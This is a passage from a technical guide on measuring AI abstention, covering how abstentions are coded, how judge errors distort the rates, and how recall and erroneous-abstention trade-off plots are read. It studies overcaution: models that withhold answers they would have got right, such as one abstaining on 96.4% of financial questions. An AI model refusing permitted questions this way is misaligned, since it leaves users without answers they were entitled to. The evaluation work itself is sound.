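A tester can identify abstentions in words by searching for set phrases or by asking another language model to judge the reply. Moon used both methods. Under the phrase rule, a reply counted as an abstention if its first sentence contained any of ten expressions, including "I don't know", "not sure", "cannot answer" and "unknown". The judge was a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, using the grading prompt from SimpleQA, which classifies a reply as "not attempted" based on its content, whether or not it openly declines.

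The two methods often disagreed. When the prompt told models to abstain if their chance of being right was below a stated threshold, the judge classed 20.4% of replies as abstentions. Replies with no abstention phrase in the first sentence accounted for 7.7 of those 20.4 percentage points. For three of the four model families, nearly all the abstentions lacked such a phrase in the first sentence. The 20% and 1% at the start of this section are the judge's and the phrase rule's figures for one reasoning model in the same study.

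The method used to code abstentions can change a model's score substantially. Moon scored OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, with 1 point for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. The average score was −0.234 with the judge's coding and −0.543 with the phrase rule, a gap of 0.309. The coding of abstentions accounted for 0.273 of the gap, and differences in the answers used for scoring accounted for the rest.

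Of 1,000 replies, the phrase rule classed 143 as answers that the judge classed as abstentions. The model's forced answers to those questions were right only 18% of the time, so treating them as answers lowered the score by about 0.33 points per question, averaged over the whole test. The phrase rule classed another 64 replies as abstentions that the judge classed as answers, which offset about 0.05 points of this drop.

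To compare the accuracy of the judge and the phrase rule, Moon labelled 300 replies by hand without seeing which model or grader they came from. A separate Claude model also labelled them, and Moon resolved the eight disagreements. On the 240 replies chosen at random, the judge matched the final labels 97.1% of the time and the phrase rule 83.8%. These figures cover grading replies as correct, wrong or abstained, so some of the phrase rule's errors concern correctness rather than abstention. On the other 60 replies, chosen because the two methods disagreed, the judge matched the final labels 86.7% of the time and the phrase rule 10%.

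A judge model isn't always better than a keyword rule. In the Korean policy study, Khoeurn and colleagues compared the two with human reviewers' verdicts on whether a reply to an unanswerable question was a refusal. The judge agreed with the reviewers in 45 of 80 cases and the keyword rule in 67. The keyword rule had an advantage because it looked for a Korean phrase meaning "cannot be confirmed", and one of the two systems tested was prompted to use exactly that phrase when it couldn't answer.

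The keyword rule's agreement with 67 of the 80 verdicts is also weaker evidence than it appears. The verdicts cover only 20 different replies, ten from each system. The rule counted all ten replies from one system as refusals and none from the other, so a rule that only checked which system wrote the reply would have scored the same. Eight of the 13 disagreements came from a single reviewer.

Phrase lists therefore work best when the prompt specifies the wording for abstaining. If models can choose their own words, a judge is usually worth using, provided that someone checks its decisions by hand.

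### Replies that hedge

Many of the difficult cases are replies that give an answer but express doubt, which Wen and colleagues call partial abstention. One example is "Probably Lyon, though I'm not sure." The SimpleQA-style rules that Pan and colleagues used would count this as an answer, because they allow a correct reply to include hedging. Moon's phrase rule would count it as an abstention, because it contains "not sure". Kirichenko and colleagues' judge might also count it as an abstention, because their definition includes expressing uncertainty or adding caveats.

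The Korean study shows how much this can affect a result. Khoeurn and colleagues tested a system of five cooperating language-model agents against a simpler one. Asked for Cheongju's 2024 budget for an on-demand bus service, the five-agent system replied that the material didn't directly state the figure, then gave general bus subsidies from 2019 and 2020. The researchers coded replies like this as hedges, separate from clean refusals and answers.

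On the ten unanswerable questions in the first run, the five-agent system hedged nine times and answered once. Its abstention rate on those questions is therefore 90% if hedges count as abstentions and 0% if they count as answers. It hedged on only one of the 90 answerable questions, so how hedges are counted hardly affects its rate of needless abstention. The simpler system refused all ten unanswerable questions and never hedged on either kind, so its results are the same under both counts. Its lead on the unanswerable questions is 10 points if hedges count as abstentions and 100 points if they count as answers.

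Human reviewers can also misunderstand the refusal question. One reviewer in the study first thought it was about whether a refusal would have been *appropriate*, and had to rate ten pairs of answers again after the researchers clarified the question.

For closed-book facts, a sensible rule is to count a reply as an answer if the model commits to something the tester can mark right or wrong, however doubtful the tone. "Probably Lyon" is an answer under this rule, while "It could be any of several French cities" isn't. The rule fits the two rates, which measure whether the model withheld an answer. But some developers want models to express doubt without withholding anything, and a third category for hedged replies is more useful to them. The tester can then compute both rates twice, once counting hedges as abstentions and once as answers, and report the range.

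Unfinished replies also need a rule. Moon limited reasoning models to a set number of tokens and counted a reply as an abstention if the model reached the limit before it finished reasoning. This is defensible because the user gets no answer, but a tighter limit can then raise the abstention rate without any change in the model.

### How judge errors distort a low rate

Even a fairly accurate judge can badly distort the erroneous-abstention rate. Kirichenko and colleagues used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to decide whether each reply was an abstention, and found it 88% accurate on replies they had labelled by hand. When real abstentions are rare, most of the replies that a judge this accurate flags as abstentions may be false alarms.

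Two properties of the judge matter here. Its sensitivity is the share of real abstentions that it recognises, and its specificity is the share of other replies that it correctly leaves unflagged. The rate the tester observes is:

Observed E = sensitivity × E + (1 − specificity) × (1 − E)

Suppose the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.88 and the true erroneous-abstention rate (E) is 5%. The judge correctly flags 0.88 × 5% = 4.4% of the answerable questions as abstentions and wrongly flags another 0.12 × 95% = 11.4%, so the observed rate is 15.8%, about three times the true one. Abstention recall (A) is distorted much less because it is usually closer to 50%. A true A of 60% would be measured as 57.6%.

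An accuracy of 88% doesn't imply that sensitivity and specificity are both 0.88. On a sample with equal numbers of abstentions and answers, a judge with sensitivity 0.79 and specificity 0.97 would be 88% accurate, and so would a judge with sensitivity 0.97 and specificity 0.79. If the true E were 5%, the first judge would give an observed E of 6.8% and the second 24.8%. A reported E depends mostly on the judge's specificity, so overall accuracy is of little use for assessing it.

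If the tester knows both figures, the formula can be reversed:

E = (observed E + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This turns the observed 15.8% back into 5%. The correction depends on how accurately specificity is estimated. If the tester measured it on 100 hand-labelled replies and the judge got 88 right, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 80% to 93%. With a sensitivity of 0.88, the upper end of that interval gives a corrected E of 11%, and the lower end gives a negative rate, which is impossible. The hand-labelled sample has to be large, or the judge much better, for the correction to be useful to a developer.

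The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors equally often on every group of replies. A model may hedge more on questions the reference model got wrong, and hedged replies are harder to judge, so the tester should estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for each row. The same applies when comparing two models, because errors that are equally common for both shrink the difference in E without changing the order, but the order can change if one model hedges more.

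These figures may be too pessimistic for short completions. Kirichenko and colleagues checked their judge on open-ended replies to a wide variety of questions, whereas a judge should rarely mistake a one-word answer like "France" for an abstention. Moon's judge did much better on short factual questions. But even with sensitivity and specificity of 0.97, a true E of 5% would be measured as 7.7%.

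When E is low, the better solution is to read the flagged replies. With 600 answerable questions and an observed rate of 15.8%, the judge flags about 95 replies, which one person can check in an afternoon. Once the false alarms are removed, the only remaining error comes from abstentions the judge missed. At a sensitivity of 0.88, these lower a true 5% to 4.4%.

### Grading the answers themselves

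Both rates also depend on whether the tester grades the reference model's answers correctly. The usual automatic method is alias matching, in which the tester lists acceptable forms of each answer and marks a reply correct if it contains one of them. Moon's version lowercases the text, removes punctuation and articles, and looks for the answer or an alias as a whole phrase.

Alias matching misses correct answers that aren't on the list. If the list contains only "San Francisco, California", the reply "San Francisco" fails, although Pan and colleagues prompt their judge to accept it when the question already implies the state. Alias matching can also accept wrong answers. If the question asks for the capital of Australia, the reply "Sydney, not Canberra" can pass because it contains "Canberra".

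The matcher's two kinds of error affect different rates. In the 1,000-question example, suppose the matcher fails to recognise 30 of the reference model's 600 correct answers, and the trained model abstains on 10% of these, as usual. The 30 questions, including 3 abstentions, move to the bottom row. E stays at 57/570, or 10%, but A falls from 60% to 243/430, or 56.5%. If the matcher instead accepts 20 wrong answers as correct, and the trained model abstains on 12 of them, A stays at 60% and E rises to 72/620, or 11.6%.

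A strict matcher therefore makes abstention recall look worse, and a lenient one makes the model look overcautious. Both examples assume that the matcher's errors are unrelated to how often the model abstains. That may not hold for obscure people and places, because their alias lists are often short and models know less about them.

A judge model can recognise correct answers in wordings that no alias list covers. When Moon compared graders on replies that both treated as attempted answers, a second judge model agreed with the main one on correctness 98.2% of the time, compared with 92.9% for alias matching. Two language models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove they are accurate, but the judges also did better than alias matching on Moon's hand-labelled replies.

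### What to disclose

Moon recommends that evaluations state how they coded abstentions and check important comparisons with a second validated method. When Moon replaced the judge with the phrase rule and alias matching, two of the study's seven main conclusions changed. Khoeurn and colleagues recommend reporting refusals, hedges and answers separately, for answerable and unanswerable questions alike. For A and E, a reader needs at least the following:

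- **Reference:** which model supplied the labels, the exact prompt, and whether the tester took one answer or many. If many, the number of samples and the cut-off.
- **Forced answers:** the second prompt, the number of questions the model refused again, and how the tester graded those refusals.
- **Abstentions:** the token, the full phrase list or the judge's name and prompt, with the rules for hedged and unfinished replies.
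- **Judge errors:** sensitivity and specificity on hand-labelled replies, for each row of the table, with the number of replies checked.
- **Answer grading:** the source of the aliases, the matching rule or grading prompt, and the results of any check by hand.
- **Sensitivity to these choices:** A and E under at least one other reasonable labelling method.

Publishing the raw replies from both models is better still, because anyone who prefers different rules can recompute the rates without rerunning the models.

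## Why must the two rates be reported together?

A model that can't distinguish the questions it would answer correctly from those it would get wrong can still score perfectly on either rate alone. If it always abstains, its abstention recall (A) is 100%, but so is its erroneous-abstention rate (E). If it never abstains, both are zero. If it abstains at random on a share q of all questions, it abstains on about that share of the questions the reference model got right and of those the reference model got wrong, so A and E are both about q.

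The random policy is the most useful comparison. In the earlier 1,000-question example, the trained model had an abstention recall of 60%, which a policy that abstains at random 60% of the time would match on average. But of the 600 questions the reference model got right, the trained model abstained on 60, while the random policy would abstain on about 360. Whatever its abstention probability, a random policy has equal A and E on average, so it lies on the diagonal of a plot of A against E. Only a gap between A and E is evidence that a model abstains selectively on questions it is likely to get wrong.

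Some benchmarks are designed so that an agent can't score well by always acting or always refusing. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and decline the other, and it gets credit only for handling both correctly. Either policy therefore scores zero. An agent that chooses at random, acting with probability q, scores q(1 − q) on average, which is at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%.

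### A benchmark that focuses on recall

Most papers don't pair their questions this way, and many report one rate prominently and the other in an appendix or not at all. The benchmark from Kirichenko and colleagues is an influential example. Its questions cover six reasons to abstain: no agreed answer exists, the premise is false, the answer is a matter of opinion, the facts may have changed since training, the context lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intent is unclear. In one question with a missing detail, the user asks how much Prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight.

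Because the benchmark's labels are fixed in advance, recall here means the share of questions labelled "abstain" on which a model abstains. The researchers also computed precision, the share of abstentions made on those questions, but focused on recall because precision was generally high.

Their main finding was that training models to reason made them abstain less. They compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from, and reported that abstention fell by an average of 24%. The averages for each model show that the 24% is in percentage points. Recall fell from 66% for Llama 3.3 70B to 46% for the version trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning, and from 71% for Qwen2.5 32B to 43% for s1.1. Accuracy on answerable questions rose by three and five points respectively.

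The fall also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets. When the researchers raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose, but its abstention recall stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. The models often invented the missing information. Sometimes they expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer.

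A fall in abstention recall doesn't by itself show that a model has become worse at choosing when to abstain. If the erroneous-abstention rate had also fallen by 24 points, the models would have become more willing to answer everything. Whether that happened depends on how many needless abstentions there were to begin with, and Kirichenko and colleagues offer precision as evidence on this.

### What high precision can hide

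In their appendix, Kirichenko and colleagues note that precision was close to 1 on most datasets for most models, and infer that models "rarely over-abstain". That inference is only as good as the mix of questions. With U unanswerable and N answerable questions:

E = A × (U/N) × (1 − precision)/precision

Suppose a model abstains on 60% of the unanswerable questions in a 1,000-question test, and about 95% of its abstentions are correct.

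| Unanswerable | Answerable | Correct abstentions | Needless abstentions | Precision | A | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 300 | 16 | 95% | 60% | 3% |
| 800 | 200 | 480 | 25 | 95% | 60% | 12.5% |
| 900 | 100 | 540 | 28 | 95% | 60% | 28% |
| 950 | 50 | 570 | 30 | 95% | 60% | 60% |

The model in the bottom row abstains at random, as if by coin flip. Its precision is 95% because 95% of the questions are unanswerable, and it would have the same precision however often it abstained.

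The inference is much more reliable on a balanced test. If half the questions are answerable and precision is 95%, E can't exceed about 5% even when A is 100%. Some of the benchmark's sets are balanced by construction, including the mathematics and science problems that appear once in full and once with the context deleted. If precision on those sets was about 95% before reasoning training, the training can have removed at most about five points of needless abstention, which doesn't make up for losing 20 or more points of recall. So I think the finding about reasoning is probably sound on those sets.

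Kirichenko and colleagues found that their system prompt describing when a model should abstain raised recall without much loss of precision. But by the same arithmetic, if recall rises while precision stays constant, E must rise in proportion. In the 900-to-100 row above, raising A from 60% to 85% at the same precision would raise E from 28% to about 40%.

Another reason for caution is that the judge's prompt included the label for whether abstaining was appropriate, with a warning that the label could be noisy. If the judge relied on this label, it would detect fewer abstentions on answerable questions, and precision would look higher than it was. Publishing E for each dataset, using a judge whose prompt omits the labels, would solve both problems.

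### Refusals without false refusals

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what information is missing. For two of its three benchmarks, it reports how often models refuse both answerable and unanswerable questions. For the third, SelfAware, it follows an earlier paper and reports only refusals on unanswerable questions, although the dataset contains both kinds.

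On SelfAware, the researchers' trained model refused 91.4% of the unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5 3B, the model they started from, refused 82.3%, and the far larger DeepSeek-V3 refused 72.1%. Qwen's 82.3% might reflect an ability to recognise SelfAware's unanswerable questions or a habit of declining anything worded like them. The missing erroneous-abstention rate, the share of answerable questions it refused, would distinguish the two. On the researchers' own benchmark, the same Qwen model refused 9.4% of unanswerable questions and 18.8% of answerable ones, which is worse than refusing at random.

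Where Liang and colleagues do report both, the training looks much more convincing. Refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, while refusals of answerable ones rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%. (The second figure covers all answerable questions, including those the model would have got wrong, so it isn't quite E.)

A version trained without a penalty for refusing answerable questions refused 82.4% of the unanswerable questions, but also 36.2% of the answerable ones. Its accuracy on answerable questions was 11 points lower than that of the version trained with the penalty. Someone comparing the two on abstention recall alone would choose the version without the penalty, which is the worse choice for most purposes.

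### One added line in a prompt

A developer can also raise recall without any training. Moon gave 12 versions of four small open models the threshold prompt described earlier, which tells a model to answer only when its chance of being correct meets a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added one line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", average abstention rose to 91%.

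The threshold itself had little effect. Raising it from 50% to 90% should have made the models more cautious, but with the extra line, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points. Abstention had little room to rise from 93%, but without the line, where it had plenty of room, the higher threshold lowered it by 5.5 points. Four of eight other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and raising the threshold increased their abstention by at most 3.4 points.

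Moon's figures also allow a rough estimate of A and E, using each model's answers under a "never abstain" prompt as the reference. Under that prompt, the models answered an average of 47% of the 500 questions correctly, or about 235. With the extra line, they answered only about 45 questions, including about 38 of those 235. So E was roughly 84% and A about 97%.

Before the line was added, the models abstained on about 100 questions. E was then at most 43%, the value if they would have got all of those questions right, and A was at most 38%, the value if they would have got them all wrong. The line therefore raised E by at least 41 points and A by at least 59. A paper that reported only abstention recall could present this as a great success, even though the models had stopped answering most of the questions they would have got right.

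The remaining answers were 84% accurate. Such high accuracy is typical of a very cautious model, so selective accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either.

### GPT-6-Astra's financial questions

The most extreme case is GPT-6-Astra's result on *FinCutBench*, where it got 53.8% of questions right when forced to choose but abstained on 96.4% when allowed to reply "IDK". Out of every 1,000 questions, the model got 538 right when forced to choose and answered only 36 when allowed to abstain. Even if all 36 were among the 538, it abstained on the other 502, so E is at least 93%. This minimum holds whether or not the option to abstain changed any of the model's answers.

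Counting gives looser limits for the other four models in the same experiment, so the table is based on the assumption that a model gives the same answer when it chooses to answer as when it is forced to.

| Model | Right when forced | Abstained when allowed | Right among answers given | A | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 53.8% | 96.4% | 98.4% | 99.9% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 41.7% | 87.4% | 75.6% | 95% | 77% |
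| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 37.5% | 84.6% | 69.9% | 93% | 71% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 35.6% | 82.9% | 57.0% | 89% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 38.0% | 63.7% | 52.2% | 72% | 50% |

Ranking the models by abstention recall gives the same order as ranking them by how often they abstain. Ranking them by erroneous-abstention rate, lowest first, nearly reverses that order. GPT-6-Astra has the highest recall but also the highest erroneous-abstention rate, so reporting either rate alone would misrepresent it.

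Some of those lost answers were guesses. Each question has four options, so a model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest gets k + (1 − k)/4 right. Setting this equal to 53.8% gives k = 38.4%. GPT-6-Astra answered at most 3.6% of the questions, so it declined at least 91% of the ones it knew.

This correction assumes that the model either knows an answer or has no information about it. If it could always rule out one wrong option, k would be about 31% and the minimum loss 88%. If it could always rule out two, k would be under 8% and the minimum loss about 53%. The loss is large under all of these assumptions, but its size depends heavily on how well the model guesses.

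### Was it right to decline?

A high E means that a model withheld correct answers, which can still be sensible if the model couldn't separate them from wrong ones. Question dates help in judging this, because *FinCutBench* sorts its facts by the month they became public. Combining several of its published averages gives a forced accuracy of about 72% for January to May 2026 and 31% for June to September.

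Declining questions from the later months was reasonable. Accuracy on them was 31%, barely above the 25% expected from blind guessing, and OpenAI gives the model's knowledge cutoff as April 30. The correct answers lost by declining were mostly lucky guesses.

For January to May, the model declined at least 935 of 1,000 questions, and it would have got at least 70% of those right. Whether it should have answered them depends on the penalty for an error. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, answering all of them would have gained about 0.4 points per question. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, and answering all of them would have lost about 0.2 points per question.

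The prompt stated no penalty. It told the model to use "IDK" only when the "available information" was insufficient to choose an option, and that no tools or internet search were available. GPT-6-Astra may have taken "available information" to mean information in the prompt, which never contained the answer. In that case, the 96.4% would reflect the wording more than the model's confidence. Running the same questions with a stated penalty, or with "if you don't know" in place of the phrase about information, would test this.

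Treating all 935 questions alike is also too generous to the model. The guessing correction suggests that it knew about 63% of the answers for those months. If it could tell these from its guesses, it should have answered them under either penalty. It was 98.4% accurate on the few it did answer, so it could pick out some questions it was nearly sure to get right. Finding out how many more it could have picked out would require knowing its confidence on the questions it declined.

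### When recall alone is enough

If every question in a test truly has no answer, there are no correct answers to withhold, so the erroneous-abstention rate (E) is undefined and abstention recall gives the test's full result. Some of the questions that Kirichenko and colleagues collected are of this kind, such as those about future events. Any definite answer to them is an error, so higher recall is always better, and one minus recall is the rate at which users asking such questions would receive an invented answer.

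Even then, the result can't show that a model is selective. The "unanswerable" label also has to remain true. If someone solves an unsolved problem, a question about it becomes answerable, and a model that then answers correctly would lose points.

Closed-book factual completion never meets this condition, because every sentence has a correct ending and the reference model can nearly always complete some of them correctly. A developer whose test contains only unanswerable questions should add matching answerable ones, as with the real and invented novels, and report E on those. Both sets need the same prompt, since Moon's single added line moved each rate by more than 40 points.

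## How is the trade-off curve plotted and read?

A trade-off plot shows each model as one dot, with its erroneous-abstention rate (E) on the horizontal axis and its abstention recall (A) on the vertical. A developer can plot several settings together to see how many more errors a cautious setting prevents and how many more correct answers it withholds.

### Making the plot

1. Fix the test set, the prompt and the rules for recognising abstentions.
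2. Run the reference model once and save its label for every question. Use these labels for every model on the plot.
3. Train or configure one model for each setting, with several random seeds if the budget allows.
4. Compute E and A for each model, with their intervals.
5. Plot E across and A up, both from 0 to 100%, and write the setting next to each point.
6. Join two points only if they differ in a single setting, and follow the order of that setting's values.

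The last step matters because readers take a line between two points as a rough estimate of the results in between. If two models differ only in a training weight, 0.2 for one and 0.4 for the other, readers can use the line to estimate roughly how a model trained with 0.3 would perform. Two unrelated training methods have no such intermediate setting.

Some papers replace E with a measure for which higher is better, so the best corner of the plot is the upper right instead of the upper left. *Omni-Persona* (2026) plots the share of answerable questions on which a model does not abstain, and *Dr. No* (2026) plots accuracy on answerable questions.

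### Corners, diagonal and dominance

This is a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) plot, which comes from signal detection and is also common in medical diagnosis. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, by Provost and Fawcett, explains how to read one for any yes-or-no classifier, and the same rules apply when "yes" means "abstain".

A model that never abstains is at the lower left of the plot, one that always abstains is at the upper right, and one that abstains at random is on the diagonal between them. Perfect abstention is at the upper left, where the model abstains on every question the reference model got wrong and on none the reference model got right. A model below the diagonal abstains at a higher rate on questions it could have answered than on the others, so reversing its decisions to answer or abstain would improve them.

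One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both rates and better on one, which puts it above, to the left, or both. A developer who cares only about these two rates never has a reason to prefer the dominated model. Often, though, neither model dominates. Take four invented settings, tested on 1,000 questions of which the reference model got 600 right:

| Setting | Correct answers withheld (of 600) | Errors prevented (of 400) | E | A |
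|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 12 | 120 | 2% | 30% |
| Medium | 60 | 240 | 10% | 60% |
| Heavy | 180 | 320 | 30% | 80% |
| Other loss | 120 | 256 | 20% | 64% |

The first three settings differ only in how strongly the training encourages abstention, so a line can join them. The fourth uses a different loss function, so it appears as a separate point. Settings that prevent more errors also withhold more correct answers, so no setting is better than another on both measures.

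### Mixing two models

Suppose a system flips a fair coin for each question to decide whether to send the question to the medium model or the heavy one. On average, it abstains on 120 of the 600 answerable questions (half of 60 plus half of 180), or 20%. It abstains on an average of 280 of the other 400 (half of 240 plus half of 320), or 70%. On the plot, this system is halfway between the two models.

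A weighted coin reaches any other point on the line. If a share w of questions goes to the second model:

E = (1 − w)E₁ + wE₂

A = (1 − w)A₁ + wA₂

This works because both models share the same reference labels, so each rate has the same denominator for both.

The mix needs no training, so it is a minimum standard for new settings. The other-loss model and the half-and-half mix have the same erroneous-abstention rate (E), 20%, but the mix has a higher abstention recall (A), 70% compared with 64%. The mix therefore dominates the other-loss model, although no single model does.

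The same argument applies to every pair of points, including the two corners, since anyone can build a system that always or never abstains. The best results from mixing therefore lie on the upper boundary of all the points, which has the shape of a string stretched over them from the lower left corner to the upper right. Provost and Fawcett call this boundary the ROC convex hull and show that a classifier below it is never the best choice, however the two kinds of error are weighted. In the example, the boundary runs through light, medium and heavy.

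If a developer knows exactly how to weigh A against E, a mix never beats the better of its two models, because its average score lies between theirs. A mix helps when there is a hard limit. If a developer will accept an E of at most 6%, the light model is the only single model that qualifies, with an A of 30%. Splitting the questions equally between light and medium also meets the limit and raises A to 45%. However, the developer has to run two models, and users who ask the same question twice may get an answer only once. Choosing the model by a fixed function of the question's text, rather than at random, would prevent the second problem.

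The boundary also somewhat overstates performance, because it runs through the models that did best on this test, and some of them did so by luck. This bias grows as a developer tries more settings. Choosing the settings on one set of questions and reporting their rates on another removes it.

### Which point is best?

That depends on how bad an error is. We can score a model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for an error, so one error cancels out λ correct answers. We assume for now that whenever the tested model answers a question, its answer is correct if and only if the reference model's was.

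- On a share p(1 − E) of all questions, the reference model was right and the tested model answers. Each earns 1.
- On a share (1 − p)(1 − A), the reference model was wrong and the tested model answers. Each loses λ.
- The rest are abstentions and earn nothing.

The mean score is therefore:

Score = p(1 − E) − λ(1 − p)(1 − A)

Raising E by a small amount e costs pe, and raising A by a small amount a gains λ(1 − p)a. The score stays the same when these are equal, so models with equal scores lie on straight lines with this slope:

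a/e = p / [λ(1 − p)]

Lines nearer the upper left have higher scores. A reader can find the best setting by sliding a ruler with this slope down from the upper left until it touches a point.

In the example, p is 0.6, so the slope is 1.5/λ. One extra percentage point of E withholds six correct answers, while one extra point of A prevents four errors. If an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good (λ = 1), each extra point of E must come with at least 1.5 extra points of A to be worthwhile. Going from light to medium raises A by 30 points and E by 8, which is well worth it, but going from medium to heavy raises both by 20, which isn't.

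The table gives each setting's total score on the 1,000 questions.

| Setting | λ = 0.25 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstain | 500 | 200 | −600 | −1,800 |
| Light | **518** | 308 | −252 | −1,092 |
| Medium | 500 | **380** | 60 | −420 |
| Heavy | 400 | 340 | **180** | −60 |
| Other loss | 444 | 336 | 48 | −384 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

As λ rises, the best choice changes from never abstaining to light at 0.1, to medium at 0.4, to heavy at 1.5, and to always abstaining at 5.25. The other loss is never the best choice. A developer may not need an exact penalty, since medium is best for any value between 0.4 and 1.5.

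When errors are penalized heavily, always abstaining can outscore a system that answers some questions. Terven and colleagues used an equivalent score, with penalties that correspond to λ of about 1.9 and 5.7. Their learned answer selector averaged −0.012 per question on NQ-Open, a set of real search questions, which is slightly worse than a system that declined every question would have scored.

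The slope also depends on the reference accuracy p, so the best setting can differ between question sets even if E, A and λ stay the same. When λ = 1, Mistral-7B's reference accuracy of 71.2% on one part of LAMA gives a slope of 2.5, and medium is best. Its reference accuracy of 35.5% on PopQA gives a slope of 0.55, and heavy is best because there are fewer correct answers to lose and more errors to prevent.

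A tester who has the six-cell table can easily correct for the assumption about unchanged answers. Each question that the reference model got right and the tested model gets wrong lowers the total by 1 + λ, and each change in the other direction raises it by the same amount. The original 1,000-question example, whose rates match the medium setting, had 30 such losses and 20 gains, which reduces the total from 60 to 20 at λ = 3.

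### A threshold on one fixed model

The cleanest way to get a whole curve is to vary a confidence threshold without changing the model. The tester makes the model answer every question, records a confidence score for each answer, and replaces every answer below the threshold with an abstention. Raising the threshold can only add abstentions, so E and A never fall. The points trace a true ROC curve from the lower left corner to the upper right. The score formula is also exact because the answers never change, provided that the reference labels come from those same answers.

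If several answers have the same confidence, the threshold has to remove them all at once. Otherwise, the curve depends on the order in which the tester lists them, as Provost and Fawcett point out. Ties are common when models state their confidence in round numbers.

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) gives a real example from a model that answers questions about images. The researchers kept the confidence scorer fixed and loosened the threshold in steps. They set each threshold according to how large a loss of correct answers they would allow on separate calibration data.

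| Allowed loss on calibration data | Correct abstention rate on the test | Correct answers lost on the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61.9% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 66.8% | 0 |
| 0.25% | 71.8% | 5 |
| 0.5% | 74.1% | 8 |
| 1% | 82.9% | 70 |

The second row dominates the first because the model abstains on more of the questions that call for abstention and loses no more answers. After that, the losses rise steeply. Gaining the first 12 points of correct abstention loses 8 answers in total, and gaining the last 9 points loses another 62. Most useful threshold curves bend this way because raising the threshold removes the least confident answers first, and few of those are right.

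If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and an abstention scores 0, an answer with probability q of being right earns q − λ(1 − q) on average. The model should therefore answer when q exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 75% for λ = 3. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) use the same cut-off in *Honesty over Accuracy*. If the confidence scores are accurate probabilities, an equal-score line touches the trade-off curve at this threshold. Near a threshold of q, every 100 extra abstentions withhold 100q correct answers and prevent 100(1 − q) errors, so the slope of the curve there is p(1 − q)/[(1 − p)q], where p is the share of questions the model would get right if it never abstained. That equals the slope of the equal-score lines exactly when q = λ/(1 + λ).

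If the scores aren't accurate probabilities, the model ends up at the wrong point on the same curve. In Terven and colleagues' study, a filter that used Qwen3-14B's raw confidence answered 71.0% of TriviaQA questions and scored −0.075 per question. After they recalibrated the confidence, the filter answered 20.2% and scored +0.024. Recalibration didn't change how the answers were ranked, so only the operating point moved. The separately trained selector ranked answers better, so it had a better curve.

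*Dr. No* makes the same distinction. Most of the confidence filters it compares move along a common boundary, catching more unanswerable questions only by losing accuracy on answerable ones. The paper's own method adjusts features inside a vision-language model. According to the paper, this moves the boundary outward, though less reliably for some kinds of unanswerable question.

### Points from separately trained models

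A model trained to abstain gives one point on the curve, and each new setting requires another training run. The new model may answer questions the previous one abstained on, and its answers to other questions may change. The curve through a family of trained models can therefore zigzag or even reverse direction.

Changing the reward for abstaining may barely change how often a model answers. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with a reinforcement-learning method that rewards correct answers and penalises errors, and repeated the training with three different rewards for abstaining. In eight of the nine combinations of model and test set, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points across the three rewards, so most combinations would appear on the plot as tight clusters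 and not curves. On PopQA, Llama 3.1 8B answered fewer questions as the reward fell, the opposite of the expected effect. It answered 45.5% when an abstention earned half a point, 43.4% when it earned nothing, and 38.2% when it lost half a point.

Other training settings can also have unpredictable effects. *TIAR* (2026) varies one weight in its training objective and finds that accuracy and abstention quality both collapse at 0.3, while 0.5 and 1.0 work well. A developer who tried only 0.3 might conclude that the method doesn't work.

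Some of the zigzag comes from seed noise, which in Terven and colleagues' runs was large enough to change which setting came out better. Mohamadi and colleagues also suspect training randomness where a model trained for one error penalty does worse at that penalty than a model trained for a neighbouring one. Plotting each seed as its own dot, with one colour per setting, makes this noise visible. If the dots for two settings overlap, the plot gives no good reason to prefer either, even if their averages line up neatly.

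To compare a trained model with a threshold curve, Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that both systems answer the same share of questions. On the (E, A) plot, systems with equal abstention rates lie on a downward line with slope −p/(1 − p). The medium setting abstains on 30% of all questions. Suppose a threshold on the base model also gives 30% abstentions, with an E of 14% and an A of 54%. The medium setting is further up the same line, so more of its abstentions are correct.

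A developer can also add a threshold to a model that already abstains, but the threshold can only add abstentions. It cannot restore answers the model has already withheld. The curve therefore starts at the model's point without the threshold and runs towards the upper right, with no part to the lower left.

### Steering a fixed model

Itai and colleagues varied abstention by changing a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. For abstention due to missing knowledge, they used 64 pairs of questions that were identical except that one named a real thing and the other an invented one. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction associated with abstaining. While Qwen3-4B was replying, they multiplied this direction by a strength m and added the result to the model's activations at one layer. Positive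 values of m should make the model abstain more, and negative values less.

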